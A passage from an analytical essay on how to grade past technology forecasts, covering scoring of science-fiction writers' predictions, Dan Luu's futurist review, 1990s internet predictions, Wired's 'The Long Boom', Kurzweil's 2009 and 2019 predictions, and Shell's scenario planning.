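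More generally, the difficulty grades may not measure how unlikely the claims had seemed. If they did, difficult claims should have come true much less often than easy ones. For the three authors together, 25 of 62 difficult claims (40%) were right, compared with 146 of the other 327 (45%). For Asimov and Clarke separately, difficult claims came true slightly more often than the rest. The numbers are small, so this could be chance. But the wording of the scale may also have contributed, because people usually call a prediction "prescient" only when it has come true.

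### Multiplying correctness by difficulty

A grader can multiply the two grades to get a single score between 0 and 10 for each claim. In 1964, for example, Asimov predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, but that a crewed expedition would be "in the works". Arb marked this as right and gave it a difficulty of at least 4. If the difficulty is 4, the score is:

2 × 4 = 8

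A stricter grader might call the prediction ambiguous because in 2014 space agencies had long-term plans for such an expedition but no scheduled mission. The score would then be 1 × 4 = 4. Another grader might split the prediction into two equally difficult claims, one right and one ambiguous, and get 8 + 4 = 12.

Asimov also predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the surface. This was wrong, and it was just as bold:

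0 × 4 = 0

A wrong claim scores zero, however bold it was, so the author loses only the chance to earn points with a better one. If the grader adds the scores, someone who makes ten claims of difficulty 5 and gets two right earns the same total as someone who makes ten claims of difficulty 1 and gets them all right. If the grader averages the scores instead, wrong claims lower the result, but an absurd guess lowers it no more than a sensible one.

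The product also rewards vagueness. An ambiguous claim of difficulty 5 scores 5, while a clear hit of difficulty 2 scores only 4. An author can therefore score well with dramatic claims that are too vague to be judged false. The product is a reasonable way to pick out the hits most worth attention, but a poor way to compare authors unless the grader also subtracts points for misses. Even then, the five levels only rank claims by difficulty, so a claim of difficulty 4 was not necessarily twice as hard as one of difficulty 2.

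### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

Karnofsky concluded that the three writers' record was "mediocre" but far from hopeless, and about what one might expect from thoughtful people making a casual attempt. Arb reached a similar verdict, reported by Leech (2022) in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky acknowledged that he had no numerical standard for "fine" and that others could judge the same predictions differently.

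Dan Luu, a software engineer, did disagree in a long review of a different group of futurists, published in September 2022. *Dan Luu: Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (Linch, 2022) reproduces his main results. Luu gave Ray Kurzweil a hit rate of 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. He could not score several others because their predictions were too vague or too few had reached their target dates.

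The choice of people explains some of the difference. Luu took his futurists from a list on Wikipedia, and many of them were known for predicting rapid, sweeping change. Several relied on one big idea, such as exponential growth in computing, so their predictions tended to fail together when that idea was wrong. Karnofsky's three writers covered a wider range of subjects, and Clarke in particular often predicted that progress would be unexciting.

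Luu also left out claims that Arb counted. He did not score statements that something "may" happen, and he usually excluded predictions that an existing trend would continue. Arb had marked some claims of both kinds as right, including one that the consequences of pollution would become more apparent. Excluding such claims removes far more hits than misses.

Finally, Luu read the remaining claims more literally and counted near misses as misses. An invented text with 20 claims shows how far these choices can move a hit rate:

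| Rule | Right | Claims counted | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore three near misses | 8 | 17 | 47% |
| Count the near misses as misses | 8 | 20 | 40% |
| Also drop four hits that could hardly have been wrong | 4 | 16 | 25% |
| Also read the claims literally, so that two more hits fail | 2 | 16 | 13% |

In the real data, near misses account for little of the gap. Luu acknowledges that the three science fiction writers still score 28–40% when near misses count as misses, well above his futurists. The rest of the gap must come from differences in who made the predictions, how the claims were selected and how literally they were read, but the published figures aren't enough to work out how much each contributed. That would require the same graders to apply one set of rules to both groups.

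Luu's rules on "may" statements and vague claims are better for measuring accuracy, but the low hit rates he found don't by themselves show that the predictors lacked foresight. If informed people had given each of a set of bold claims a 2% chance, a 7% hit rate would be impressive. Luu replies, in effect, that Kurzweil's hits were mostly his boring predictions, so Kurzweil deserves no credit for the boldness of the others. That is a good answer for Kurzweil, but it depends on Luu's own judgment of which predictions were boring.

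Luu also looked at people he remembered as accurate. He gave the programmer Steve Yegge 50%, and accepted the economist Bryan Caplan's report that he had won all 23 of his bets. Luu concluded that deep knowledge of a subject makes predictions more accurate. The comparison can't establish this, because he chose these people partly for having done well, as he admits. Caplan's perfect record is even weaker evidence about expertise, because he mostly bets against other people's unrealistic claims. Someone who bets this way can have an excellent hit rate and still miss every important change, like a forecaster who always says "no tornado".

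Both men care about the dispute because of what it implies for forecasts about AI. Karnofsky argues that recent forecasters have gathered more evidence, weighed counterarguments and stated probabilities, so they should do better than novelists guessing casually. He adds that their warnings would be worth taking seriously even if their record were only as good as Asimov's or Heinlein's. Luu thinks that much of this work uses the same methods as the old futurists, with probabilities added at the end. Neither set of hit rates can settle this, because Arb's data contain no careful forecasts to compare with the casual ones, and Luu did not grade the outcomes of the recent AI forecasts he criticises. In a comment on Linch's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that old failures should barely change our opinion of a careful analysis, because we can examine its reasoning directly. This is persuasive for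 readers who know the subject well enough to spot a bad assumption. Others have to rely more on track records, even ones as hard to interpret as these.

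## 1990s predictions about the internet and computing

Karnofsky and Luu both started with lists of well-known people. Elon University, in North Carolina, started with a topic instead and collected more than 4,000 predictions that people made about the internet in the early 1990s.

### The Elon collection

Janna Quitney Anderson, who taught communications at Elon, built the collection with her students in the early 2000s, based on an idea from the Pew Internet Project's director. The team spent a month choosing 200 "Internet personalities" of the early 1990s from papers, books, magazines and websites, then eight months searching for those names in books, newspaper databases and search engines such as Google. Elon University says they also kept any other prediction from the period that they came across, so the collection includes about a thousand people.

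Literal's *Imagining the Internet*, a description of Anderson's book on the subject, lists several recurring predictions: the death of privacy, the end of property as people knew it, a paperless society, 500 channels of interactive television, world peace, and human extinction after a takeover by machines. Other predictions from the time were much smaller. New Statesman (2016) quotes Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, looking forward in 1995 to the day his daughter would find a rolled-up colour screen in her cereal packet. He gave no date, so the prediction can't be graded as wrong.

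The Elon collection shows what people were saying in 1993, which graders need when they set a baseline, but it is a poor guide to how accurate technology forecasters were, because the researchers already knew that the internet had succeeded when they chose their subject. Suppose 1,000 enthusiasts wrote about the internet in 1993 and another 1,000 wrote about interactive television, and that 60% of the first group and 5% of the second turned out to be right. Enthusiasts as a whole would have been right 32.5% of the time, but a researcher who searched only for the winning technology would report 60%. The same search makes sceptics look worse than they were, because it finds those who wrongly dismissed the internet and misses most of those who rightly dismissed something else. The collection includes some predictions about interactive television, so the bias is only partial, but its size is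 unknown.

### Two confident sceptics

One of the best-known wrong predictions about the internet came from Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard. In December 1995 he wrote in the trade magazine *InfoWorld* that the internet would collapse catastrophically during 1996. AOL, then a leading online service, went down for 19 hours in August 1996, but the internet kept growing. Metcalfe had promised to eat his words if he was wrong, and in 1997 he blended the column with liquid and drank it in front of a conference audience.

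Clifford Stoll, an astronomer famous for tracking down a hacker, published a sceptical essay in *Newsweek* in February 1995. He scoffed at the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet, and wrote that no online database would replace the daily newspaper. Amazon began selling books online five months later. Stoll also complained that the internet was full of information with no editors to separate the reliable from the worthless, and that online contact was a poor substitute for meeting people. Those complaints have held up much better than his commercial forecasts, though they are harder to grade.

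Metcalfe deserves some credit for giving a date, which meant he could not deny being wrong once it passed. His case is only weak evidence against Luu's suggestion that deep knowledge of a subject makes predictions accurate, because people remember the column for being so wrong, and nobody has collected the cautious, correct things that other network engineers wrote in 1995.

### "The Long Boom"

*Wired*, the magazine most closely associated with 1990s enthusiasm for technology, published "The Long Boom" in July 1997. Peter Schwartz, a futurist who had run scenario planning at Shell, and Peter Leyden, an editor at the magazine, wrote the article as a history of the world from 1980 to 2020, looking back from 2020. They call it "a scenario, one possible future", but the cover read "We're facing 25 years of prosperity", which is a forecast.

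The central claim is about growth. Slope of Hope, a financial blog, quotes the article as saying that the world economy could eventually double every dozen years, which requires growth of about 6% a year. The later book version was firmer, and Knowledge at Wharton quotes it as expecting sustainable growth of 4% to 6%. On Pedersen and colleagues' figures for 1990 to 2018, actual growth was 2.8% or 3.4% a year, depending on how one converts currencies. Over the 23 years from 1997 to 2020, those rates lead to very different worlds:

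| Growth per year | Size of the economy after 23 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| 6%, top of the range | 3.8 |
| 4%, bottom of the range | 2.5 |
| 3.4%, actual, adjusted for prices | 2.2 |
| 2.8%, actual, market exchange rates | 1.9 |

So growth fell below the bottom of the range, though only slightly on the more favourable measure. A guess of 3% would have been closer.

Today's readers encounter most of the article's other dated claims through its critics, mainly Dunn (2022), in *The end of the Long Boom*, and Karpf, in *The Curse of the Long Boom*.

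| Claim | Date | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising tax revenue ends the US deficit | About 2000 | Surpluses from 1998 to 2001, deficits since | Hit, but brief |
| Britain joins the euro | Early 2000s | It never joined | Miss |
| Russia has a sound economy, with little risk of reversal | About 2005 | Fast growth until 2008, later stagnation and war | Half right |
| Videophones catch on | About 2005 | Video calls spread gradually over the next decade | Late |
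| Electric cars bring the end of oil | 2008 | The oil price reached a record | Miss |
| Intel builds a chip with a billion transistors | About 2010 | Intel did so in 2005 | Hit, early |
| People reach Mars | 2020 | Nobody has gone | Miss |

A strict grader would count two of the seven predictions as correct, and a generous one who accepts the half-right and late claims would count four. Neither score is a reliable measure of the whole article of about 11,000 words, because critics don't choose quotations at random. Critics also don't always grade carefully. Karpf lists the budget claim among the predictions he finds hard to read today, but it came true on time. Dunn counts videophones as a success because the iPhone appeared in 2007, but the first iPhone could not make video calls.

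Schwartz and Leyden's correct prediction about transistors was also easier than it looks. Intel's main new processor of 1997 had 7.5 million transistors. At the usual rate of one doubling every two years, reaching a billion would take about seven doublings, or 14 years. That gives 2011, almost exactly the date they predicted.

Leyden has defended the article at least twice. In Salon's *"The Long Boom" is back!* (2002), published after the dot-com crash, he said that the boom was continuing and would just take longer than most people had thought. He also said that the weak stock market was not a sign of trouble in the economy. Twenty years later, in an essay that Karpf quotes, he offered the stock market as evidence that the story had come true, because the Dow Jones index rose from 5,000 in 1995 to 30,000 in 2020. Starting from 1995 also helps his case, because the index was already close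 to 8,000 when the article appeared, so it rose about fourfold after the prediction, not sixfold.

### The ten spoilers

A box in the article listed ten things that could cut the boom short, including a new cold war between the United States and China, Russia becoming a kleptocracy or threatening Europe, a breakdown of European integration, soaring energy prices and an uncontrollable plague. The list went viral in 2021, and Snopes' *Did Wired Mag Publish ‘Scary Accurate’ Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?* confirmed that it was genuine.

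Readers disagree about how many of the ten happened. An essay on The Good Men Project, an online magazine, says about half, perhaps more. Kottke, in *Revisiting the Long Boom*, counts seven and thinks a couple of the others come close. Leyden himself says all ten appeared "in some form".

The full entries are much more specific than their headings. The plague kills "upward of 200 million people", while Covid-19 killed about 7 million by official counts and several times that by broader estimates, still far short of the figure. The entry on Europe has east and west failing to reunite, but the European Union admitted eight formerly communist countries in 2004, and the other members carried on after Britain left. The entry on energy requires alternative sources to fail, but solar and wind power became cheap. Read literally, only the entry on Russia clearly came true, though the one on China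 came close. Even the entry on Russia was fairly safe, since the article described the country's economy in the 1990s as "Mafia-style capitalism" and the spoiler was that this would continue.

The list still deserves a little credit. In 1997, Schwartz and Leyden told a large and optimistic readership that a pandemic or a cold war with China was possible, and anyone who took the warning seriously would have been better prepared. But they gave no likelihoods, and Karpf points out that the article hardly discusses the dangers outside the box that lists them.

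The list is much weaker as an excuse. "The conditions weren't met" is normally an acceptable defence when the conditions were stated in advance, as they were here. But if each spoiler had only a 10% chance of happening over 25 years, independently of the others, the chance of avoiding all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Authors who believed that any one of these events could end the boom should not have announced it on the cover. If they meant only that the boom would happen provided nothing serious went wrong, they were making a projection with very demanding conditions, and they can't claim the good years as a successful forecast.

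In Leyden's version, all ten spoilers appeared and the boom went on regardless. This makes it hard to defend both the prediction of a boom and the box of spoilers. If the events were as severe as the box described and did no lasting harm, the article was wrong about how much damage they could do. If they were mild, they were not the events the box described.

Together, the boom and the ten ways to lose it also cover most possible futures. The text would have clearly failed only if growth had been slow with no crisis to blame for it. The essay on The Good Men Project suggests that Schwartz and Leyden could have written three or four scenarios, as planners normally do, and used the dangers to shape the others. A single story with a list of exceptions works as a forecast, whatever it is called. Leyden has kept to the single-story format. *The Great Progression* (Socrates, 2026) is an interview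 with him about a forthcoming book that maps the years from 2025 to 2050.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, made an unusually large number of predictions for specific years in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which describes the world in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He believes that information technology improves exponentially and that the trend is regular enough to use for forecasting.

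In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded his 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, and reported a success rate of 86%.

For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade them from 1 (true) through 3 (cannot decide) to 5 (false). Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order, so that those who gave up early would not all grade the same ones. A separate group worked through nearly the same list on Youtopia, a volunteering site. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports how the grades for 2019 were distributed.

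| Graders | Year predicted | Statements | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil's row leaves out the 12% of his predictions that he called partly correct, and his 86% includes the "essentially correct" ones. Luu's figure of 7% doesn't belong in the table because he graded a different list of predictions, taken from Wikipedia.

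Most of the gap between Kurzweil's grades and the volunteers' comes from vague wording. Armstrong told his volunteers to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood, and not to give an ambiguous statement the benefit of the doubt. Kurzweil did the opposite. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. His evidence included a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counted cameras and music players as portable computers.

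Self-grading seems to produce high marks. Hines, a futurist, gave Kahn and Wiener 49% under strict grading, but he reports on his blog, Hinesight, that he found 66% of his own team's 1990s forecasts correct and another 22% essentially correct. Those forecasts were for 2025, and he graded them well over a decade before then.

The score also depends on how the grader divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil first counted only 108 predictions for 2009 in the book, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, and he gave himself 94% on those. Armstrong's list treated a sentence about intelligent roads and the remark after it, that local roads would still be mostly conventional, as separate predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so a failed prediction about roads scored 50%.

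The volunteers also disagreed with one another. For each 2019 statement, Armstrong calculated the standard deviation of the grades, which is 0 if everyone agrees and 2 if half the graders answer "true" and half "false". An even spread over all five grades gives 1.4. The average was 0.97, so the graders agreed moderately. They disagreed most, at 1.7, about whether computing was so widespread that a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue". They were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they marked false.

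Armstrong concluded that even 30% was much better than chance. When readers asked what chance would be, he said that his comparison was a subjective impression and that there was no decent way to work out a base rate. One reader remembered marking in the margins of the book, as a high-school student, which predictions seemed believable. A grader would need evidence of this kind, though that copy may no longer exist.

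### When a prediction comes true late

Kurzweil's main reply to his critics is that many of his failed predictions were only a few years early. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test, by passing for human in conversation, by 2029. If a computer first passes in 2033, he writes, Kapor will win the money but Kurzweil's view of the future will have been "essentially correct", because his critics expect it to take centuries or never happen.

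That is fair as a comparison with rivals. It also makes sense when progress is exponential, because a large error in quantity can be a small error in time. Kurzweil predicted that the top supercomputer would reach 20 petaflops (20 quadrillion operations a second) by 2009. In late 2010 the fastest machine ran at about an eighth of that speed, and one critic, pointing to that gap, called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong". Kurzweil described the same miss as three years, because IBM delivered a machine with a peak speed of 20 petaflops in 2012.

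Kurzweil gave himself credit too soon for the 12 predictions he called "essentially correct." In 2010 they had not yet come true, but he expected them to within a couple of years. Sometimes he postponed the date instead. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. Luu found that by 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, which was then 13 years away.

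Allowing more time for predictions to come true also makes any forecaster look better. Suppose each item on a list of inventions has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year. About 40% will have arrived after ten years and about 64% after twenty, even if the list's author had no foresight. A late hit therefore deserves credit only if it came sooner than informed people expected at the time. Some readers will count any late hit as a miss. Kurzweil says he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing, and by that standard a prediction that comes true three years late can be a miss.

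There is no reliable count of how many of the 2019 misses have come true since. Some software predictions have done well. One reader of Armstrong's results noted in 2020 that live captions, speech recognition and translation in ordinary conversation had become practical only in the previous few years. The hardware and virtual reality predictions mostly still haven't come true. Manufacturers still make chips from silicon, not carbon nanotubes, data centres still use spinning disks, and nobody sells a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. Kurzweil also predicted that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely. Both predictions seemed to come true in 2020 because of the pandemic, but largely stopped being true when it ended. A grader who had checked only in 2020 would have recorded two late hits for a reason unrelated to Kurzweil's argument.

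The delays will be easier to interpret in a few years. If Kurzweil's predictions were ten years early, most of those for 2019 should be true by 2029. If progress takes twice as long as he expected, they should be true around 2039, because he made them 20 years ahead. A commenter on the 2020 results gave the first explanation a 15% chance and the second 25%. Armstrong instead expected a mixture of predictions that were right, premature and wrong.

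### Capability, timing, adoption and social effects

Predictions about raw computing power did best in these texts. The predicted billion transistors came early, and the 20 petaflops came three years late. Kurzweil said in the 1980s that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. These predictions also had the clearest trend to follow. Timing got worse for predictions further ahead, as volunteers accepted 42% of Kurzweil's statements for 2009 and 24% of those for 2019, though the later predictions were also bolder.

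Both optimists and sceptics had trouble predicting which technologies people would adopt. Kurzweil tended to assume that people would use whatever engineers could build, but for years before 2020 companies could have held most of their meetings online and preferred not to. Stoll assumed that online shopping would stay as awkward as it was in 1995.

Predictions of social change did worst, especially the political ones in "The Long Boom". Predictions that a social problem would persist did much better. The two statements about 2019 that volunteers rated most accurate were that an underclass would still exist and that privacy would still be a major political issue.

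This pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It rests on one article, one book and two short pieces of scepticism, all famous, and nobody sorted the claims into types before grading them. One reader who searched the 2019 grades for statistical clusters found no dominant pattern, and the strongest one explained only 14% of the variation. The claims also overlap. All five statements that volunteers unanimously marked false were about virtual reality, so much of the apparent evidence about adoption could be a single mistake counted five times.

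## Judging scenarios by the decisions they changed: Shell

Many scenario planners would reject the grades described so far. They think a scenario succeeds if it prepares people for what comes, even if its details prove wrong. Their favourite example is Royal Dutch Shell. In the popular version, Shell's planners imagined the oil crisis of October 1973 in advance, its managers reacted faster than their rivals, and the company rose from one of the weakest big oil companies to one of the strongest. Documents from the time support the claim about foresight fairly well, but the evidence that this foresight made Shell money is much weaker.

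### What the scenarios said before October 1973

Michael Jefferson joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974 and kept the planning team's booklets. *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) describes a Shell study from January 1971 that took a "probabilistic approach". The study apparently treated an oil price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975 as inconceivable, so its range was too narrow even though it used probabilities.

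Pierre Wack, who led the scenario team, wrote in *Scenarios* (*Harvard Business Review*, 1985) that the team's first four scenarios covered a wide range of futures, but top managers found nothing in them to act on. The planners then studied what each oil-producing country would want. Saudi Arabia, for example, would soon earn more from oil than it could usefully spend, so it would do better to leave some in the ground.

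In September 1972 the team presented six new scenarios. In the three "A" scenarios, producers restrict supply and prices rise sharply around 1975, when an agreement on their revenues was due for renegotiation. In the three "B" scenarios, the world somehow avoids this.

The planners thought the A scenarios much more likely, and wrote the B scenarios mainly to show managers how much they had to assume to be optimistic. One B scenario required three "miracles". The first was huge discoveries in every oil region at once. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance. If there were three regions and their chances were independent, the chance of huge discoveries in all three would be 0.3³, or about 3%. The other two miracles were that producers would pump as much as consumers wanted, and that no war or accident would interrupt supply. The team used a probability to discredit a scenario,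 although it assigned none to the set as a whole.

Jefferson found that the highest price in the January 1973 scenario book was $6.15 a barrel. In May 1973 the planners issued a separate report with a single scenario. They warned of a threat to the industrialised world but called their assumption "extreme".

War broke out in the Middle East that October, Arab producers imposed an embargo, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled to more than $10. The A scenarios were right that prices would rise and that the main cause would be a political decision to restrict supply. They put the disruption about two years too late, and their highest price was little more than half the actual one.

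The warning was also less unusual than the legend suggests. Turnbull's *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (2022) notes that other oil companies also warned governments of shortages. The historian Jenny Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) mentions a BP study that predicted OPEC, the producers' organisation, would limit supply. Jefferson recalls telling Shell's chairman to expect $10–12, which was more accurate than any of the scenarios, but his only evidence is his memory.

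Sources disagree even on when the team first used its most famous image, which compared the coming crisis to river rapids. Wack says it was in the 1973 scenarios, before the embargo. Jefferson says the image first appeared in a report of October 1974, a year after the embargo began. The business journalist Art Kleiner, writing in strategy+business, dates it to 1975. The scenarios of 1972 and early 1973 still count as foresight whichever date is right, but a grader should rely on dated documents rather than memoirs.

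### What managers did

Wack himself estimated that in the months after the September 1972 presentation, "no more than a third" of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. He thought the 1973 versions worked much better, but he wrote that the events of that October convinced any managers who still had doubts. The scenarios may therefore have done more to help managers understand the crisis once it began than to make them prepare for it.

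Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, questions whether the scenarios were directly linked to Shell's strategy or financial success. Turnbull, who used Wack's papers and British government archives, replies that the scenarios did influence the company. Shell's leaders decided to warn the governments of oil-importing countries, and planners were visiting those governments in October 1973. Current and former oil-company staff also brought scenarios and ideas about saving energy into Edward Heath's British government. Turnbull has good evidence that the scenarios influenced policy, but it doesn't show that they affected profit.

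Shell's 1973 purchase of half of Gulf General Atomic, a reactor business, is one of the clearest cases of a scenario leading to an investment. Jefferson says the purchase resulted from Shell's 1971 scenario work, in which planners expected higher oil prices to favour coal and nuclear power. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices, and its partner bought it out in 1981. The planners were right that oil would become expensive, but the investment still lost money because higher oil prices did not reduce the cost of building reactors.

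A later decision looks better. In 1981 senior managers were encouraging Shell's refinery planners to make a case for expansion. Jefferson, by then a planner for Shell's European business, used a scenario called "Hard Times" to talk them out of it. Oil demand was weak for years afterwards, so this was probably a good decision, though the only account of it comes from Jefferson, who takes credit for it.

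### What people claimed later

The claims grew over time. In an anniversary booklet, Shell (2013) credited the 1973 scenarios with gains "running into the billions of dollars" from selling refineries or choosing not to replace them. According to the introduction to Wack's article, Shell sold its surplus oil in 1981, before prices fell, while rivals were stockpiling. Jeremy Bentham, then head of Shell's scenario team, said in EarthSky's *Jeremy Bentham on scenario planning for crucial choices in uncertain times* that scenarios had helped Shell understand the oil price problems of the 1970s in advance and make good decisions.

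Fosbrook traces how the story became a legend. Two early publications, a 1979 article by Shell planners and a 1980 article by one of its managing directors, treat scenarios as an ordinary planning tool and do not mention Wack. In 1989 Kleiner wrote a commissioned article that presented Wack as a visionary. Kleiner then ghost-wrote three books that repeated the story, two of them for former Shell planners. Shell insiders also organised and financed the only public archive of the scenarios. This shows that people had reasons to promote the story, but it does not show that the story is false. However, according to Fosbrook, even Jefferson and two other former Shell insiders dismiss the idea that the company foresaw the oil crises of 1973 and 1979 through its scenarios, calling it an "urban legend".

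### Shell's later scenarios

Jefferson's history also makes it possible to check some of the later scenarios against what happened:

| Scenario | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Both scenarios of 1974 | Non-fossil sources supply 42–45% of electricity by 1980 | About 30% |
| 1976 update | Nuclear power nears 50% of electricity by 1990 | About 17% |
| 1977 scenarios | Solar panels have no major impact before the early decades of the 21st century | Correct |
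| "Hard Times", 1979 | The oil price rises sharply, falls, then partly recovers | Correct by 1986 |
| "New Frontiers", 1992 | By 2020, renewables are cheaper than fossil fuels in many places | Correct |
| "People Power", 1998 | The European Union ratifies the Kyoto climate treaty and the United States does not | Correct |
| "Dynamics as Usual", 2001 | Wind and solar grow by about 20% a year for two decades, then renewables stall | Wind about 22%, solar about 40%, no stall |

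Both 1974 scenarios erred in the same direction, so the set failed the coverage test. The 1976 update, however, included a "nuclear disappointment" case, which allowed for the update's main figure being too high. The 1977 planners were right about when solar power would matter, but they suggested that its cost might fall by 90% between 1985 and 2000. It fell by only about half.

Some of the correct claims were harder to make than others. The oil price had already risen sharply by November 1979, so only the fall and the recovery in "Hard Times" required foresight. "People Power" was fairly safe, because the US Senate had voted 95–0 in 1997 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries. It also described campaigners pressuring oil companies, three years after Greenpeace forced Shell to abandon its plan to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil-storage buoy. The 1992 claim about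 renewables was much harder, since solar power was then far more expensive than coal. But it came from only one of two scenarios, and Shell did not say which it thought more likely.

The error in the 2001 scenario was larger than it looks from the growth rates. At 20% a year, output grows 38-fold in 20 years, but at 40% it grows more than 800-fold. In the scenario, solar power succeeded only in niche markets.

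Shell's admirers also credit it with foreseeing change in the Soviet Union. Peter Schwartz, who ran the scenario team in the 1980s, writes in *The Art of the Long View* (1991) that in 1983 his team wrote a scenario called "The Greening of Russia", in which economic failure forces the country to open up. He says the team also told managers to watch for the rise of Mikhail Gorbachev. If so, this was impressive, but Schwartz published his account after the outcome was known, and Kleiner ghost-wrote the book.

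Jefferson says Wack and his closest colleague, Ted Newland, did not prepare soon enough for the oil price collapse of the mid-1980s, although "Hard Times" had described it. He also thinks the optimistic 1970s scenario "A New Belle Epoque" was probably useless.

Jefferson judges that new technology has spread near the fast end of the ranges in the scenarios published since 2008, and that climate policy has moved near the slow end. He gives no figures for this comparison, and he worked with or knew many of the planners. Some recent scenarios need a different test. "Sky", from 2018, starts from the goals of the Paris climate agreement and works backwards to describe how the world could meet them by 2070, so missing those goals would not make it a bad forecast.

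### Usefulness as a standard

Shell's planners would say that a table of hits and misses tests the wrong thing. In Harvard Business Review (2013), Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers, both formerly of Shell, write that its scenario planning was never really about prediction. A speaker in a video on Shell's website says that scenarios are really about how people make decisions in the present. Wack wanted to change how managers pictured the world. In his second 1985 article, also titled *Scenarios*, he recalls hearing a futurist present six beautifully written scenarios. Wack told him they were "impenetrable" because managers would not know what to do with them.

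Jamais Cascio, a scenario writer at the Institute for the Future, similarly argues in an article for the institute that a scenario should be "usefully wrong", meaning that it gives readers new insights even when it misses. When he reviewed his forecast from 2010, he found that the pessimistic parts had been the most accurate. He had assumed that by 2020 governments would finally be willing to act on climate change, and he recognised this optimism as a recurring fault in his work. That is a good use of an old forecast, but he could learn from it only because he first checked what it had got wrong.

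Usefulness does not free the grader from probabilities either. Suppose a company can spend $10 million on equipment that will save it $100 million if its oil supply is disrupted:

Chance of disruption 30%: 0.3 × 100 − 10 = a gain of $20 million on average

Chance of disruption 5%: 0.05 × 100 − 10 = a loss of $5 million on average

The purchase makes sense only if the chance of the disruption is above 10%. If the chance was really 5% and the disruption happened anyway, a grader who looked only at the result would give credit for a poor decision that turned out well by luck.

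Wack's team partly solved this by writing two "phantom" scenarios, in which the crisis came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too soon. In the example, a company regrets $10 million if it prepares and no disruption comes, and $90 million if it doesn't prepare and one does. A manager who wants to avoid the worst regret would therefore prepare, without needing a probability. But the same rule would justify spending $10 million on a disruption with a one-in-a-million chance, so somebody still has to judge likelihood.

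Anyone applying this standard also has to specify whom a scenario is useful to. Turnbull argues that Shell promoted energy saving partly to weaken the case for nationalising oil, and Andersson reads the scenarios as contrasting a prosperous world led by companies with a declining one run by governments. A scenario could persuade ministers and serve Shell well while giving them a distorted picture.

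### How to measure whether scenarios helped

A fair test would start with records of decisions. The grader would list each option the company bought because of a scenario, such as a refinery that could process several kinds of crude, along with its date and cost. The grader would also note which warning signs managers had agreed to watch and whether they noticed those signs before their rivals did. The grader could then count the days from the embargo until each company cancelled its orders for tankers and refineries. The grader would consider profit last, because so many other things affect it.

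Shell had other advantages. It owned less Middle Eastern oil than several of its rivals, so it had less to lose when producing countries took over their oilfields. It also had a share of the large Brent field in the North Sea, discovered in 1971. Wack himself says that Shell was already more decentralised than other major oil companies, which helped it adjust. Andersson notes that the price rise brought the oil companies spectacular profits, whether or not they had used scenarios.

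Nobody can test how Shell would have done in the 1970s without its scenario team. Even if the seven largest oil companies had all been equally well run, one would still have done best, and each would have had a one-in-seven chance of being that company. People study Shell's planning because Shell did well. If another company had done best, business schools might now teach its planning methods instead.

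Wack estimated that only a third of Shell's decision centres acted on the scenarios, so a better comparison may be between those centres and the rest. A historian could compare how much each group invested in refineries and tankers in 1973, and how quickly each changed its plans. A difference wouldn't prove that the scenarios helped, because the managers who acted on them may simply have been better managers.

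### Experiments on scenario planning

Experiments can remove that problem because the researchers decide who uses scenarios. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) studied the framing effect, the tendency to choose differently when someone describes the same facts as gains instead of losses. They found that the effect was smaller among people who had used scenario planning, and that these people also scored higher on a measure of decision quality.

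Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) worked with experts who judged long-term investments in transport infrastructure. After reading a scenario, the experts tended to favour an investment more if it did well in that scenario and less if it did badly. Scenarios did not generally make them less confident, but working with several made them prefer more flexible investments.

These studies support the first step in the Shell story, that scenarios change judgments. They do not show that the new judgments led to better results years later. A preference for flexibility helps only if the benefits of flexibility outweigh its drawbacks. The studies also found that experts' judgments follow the scenario they are given. This can mislead them, because a scenario in which nuclear power thrives will make nuclear power look attractive, as it did at Shell. Tetlock's experts likewise gave too much probability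 to futures they had imagined in detail.

A company could run a stronger test by choosing at random which of its divisions use scenarios, but it would need many divisions. Suppose scenario planning raises the share of divisions that respond well to a crisis from 50% to 60%. An experimenter would need almost 400 divisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the usual statistical formula, and Shell had only about 300 companies in total. If the share rose to 70%, about 90 in each group would be enough. Even then, all the divisions would face the same crisis, so the result might not apply to the next one.

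### False alarms and warnings that people heed

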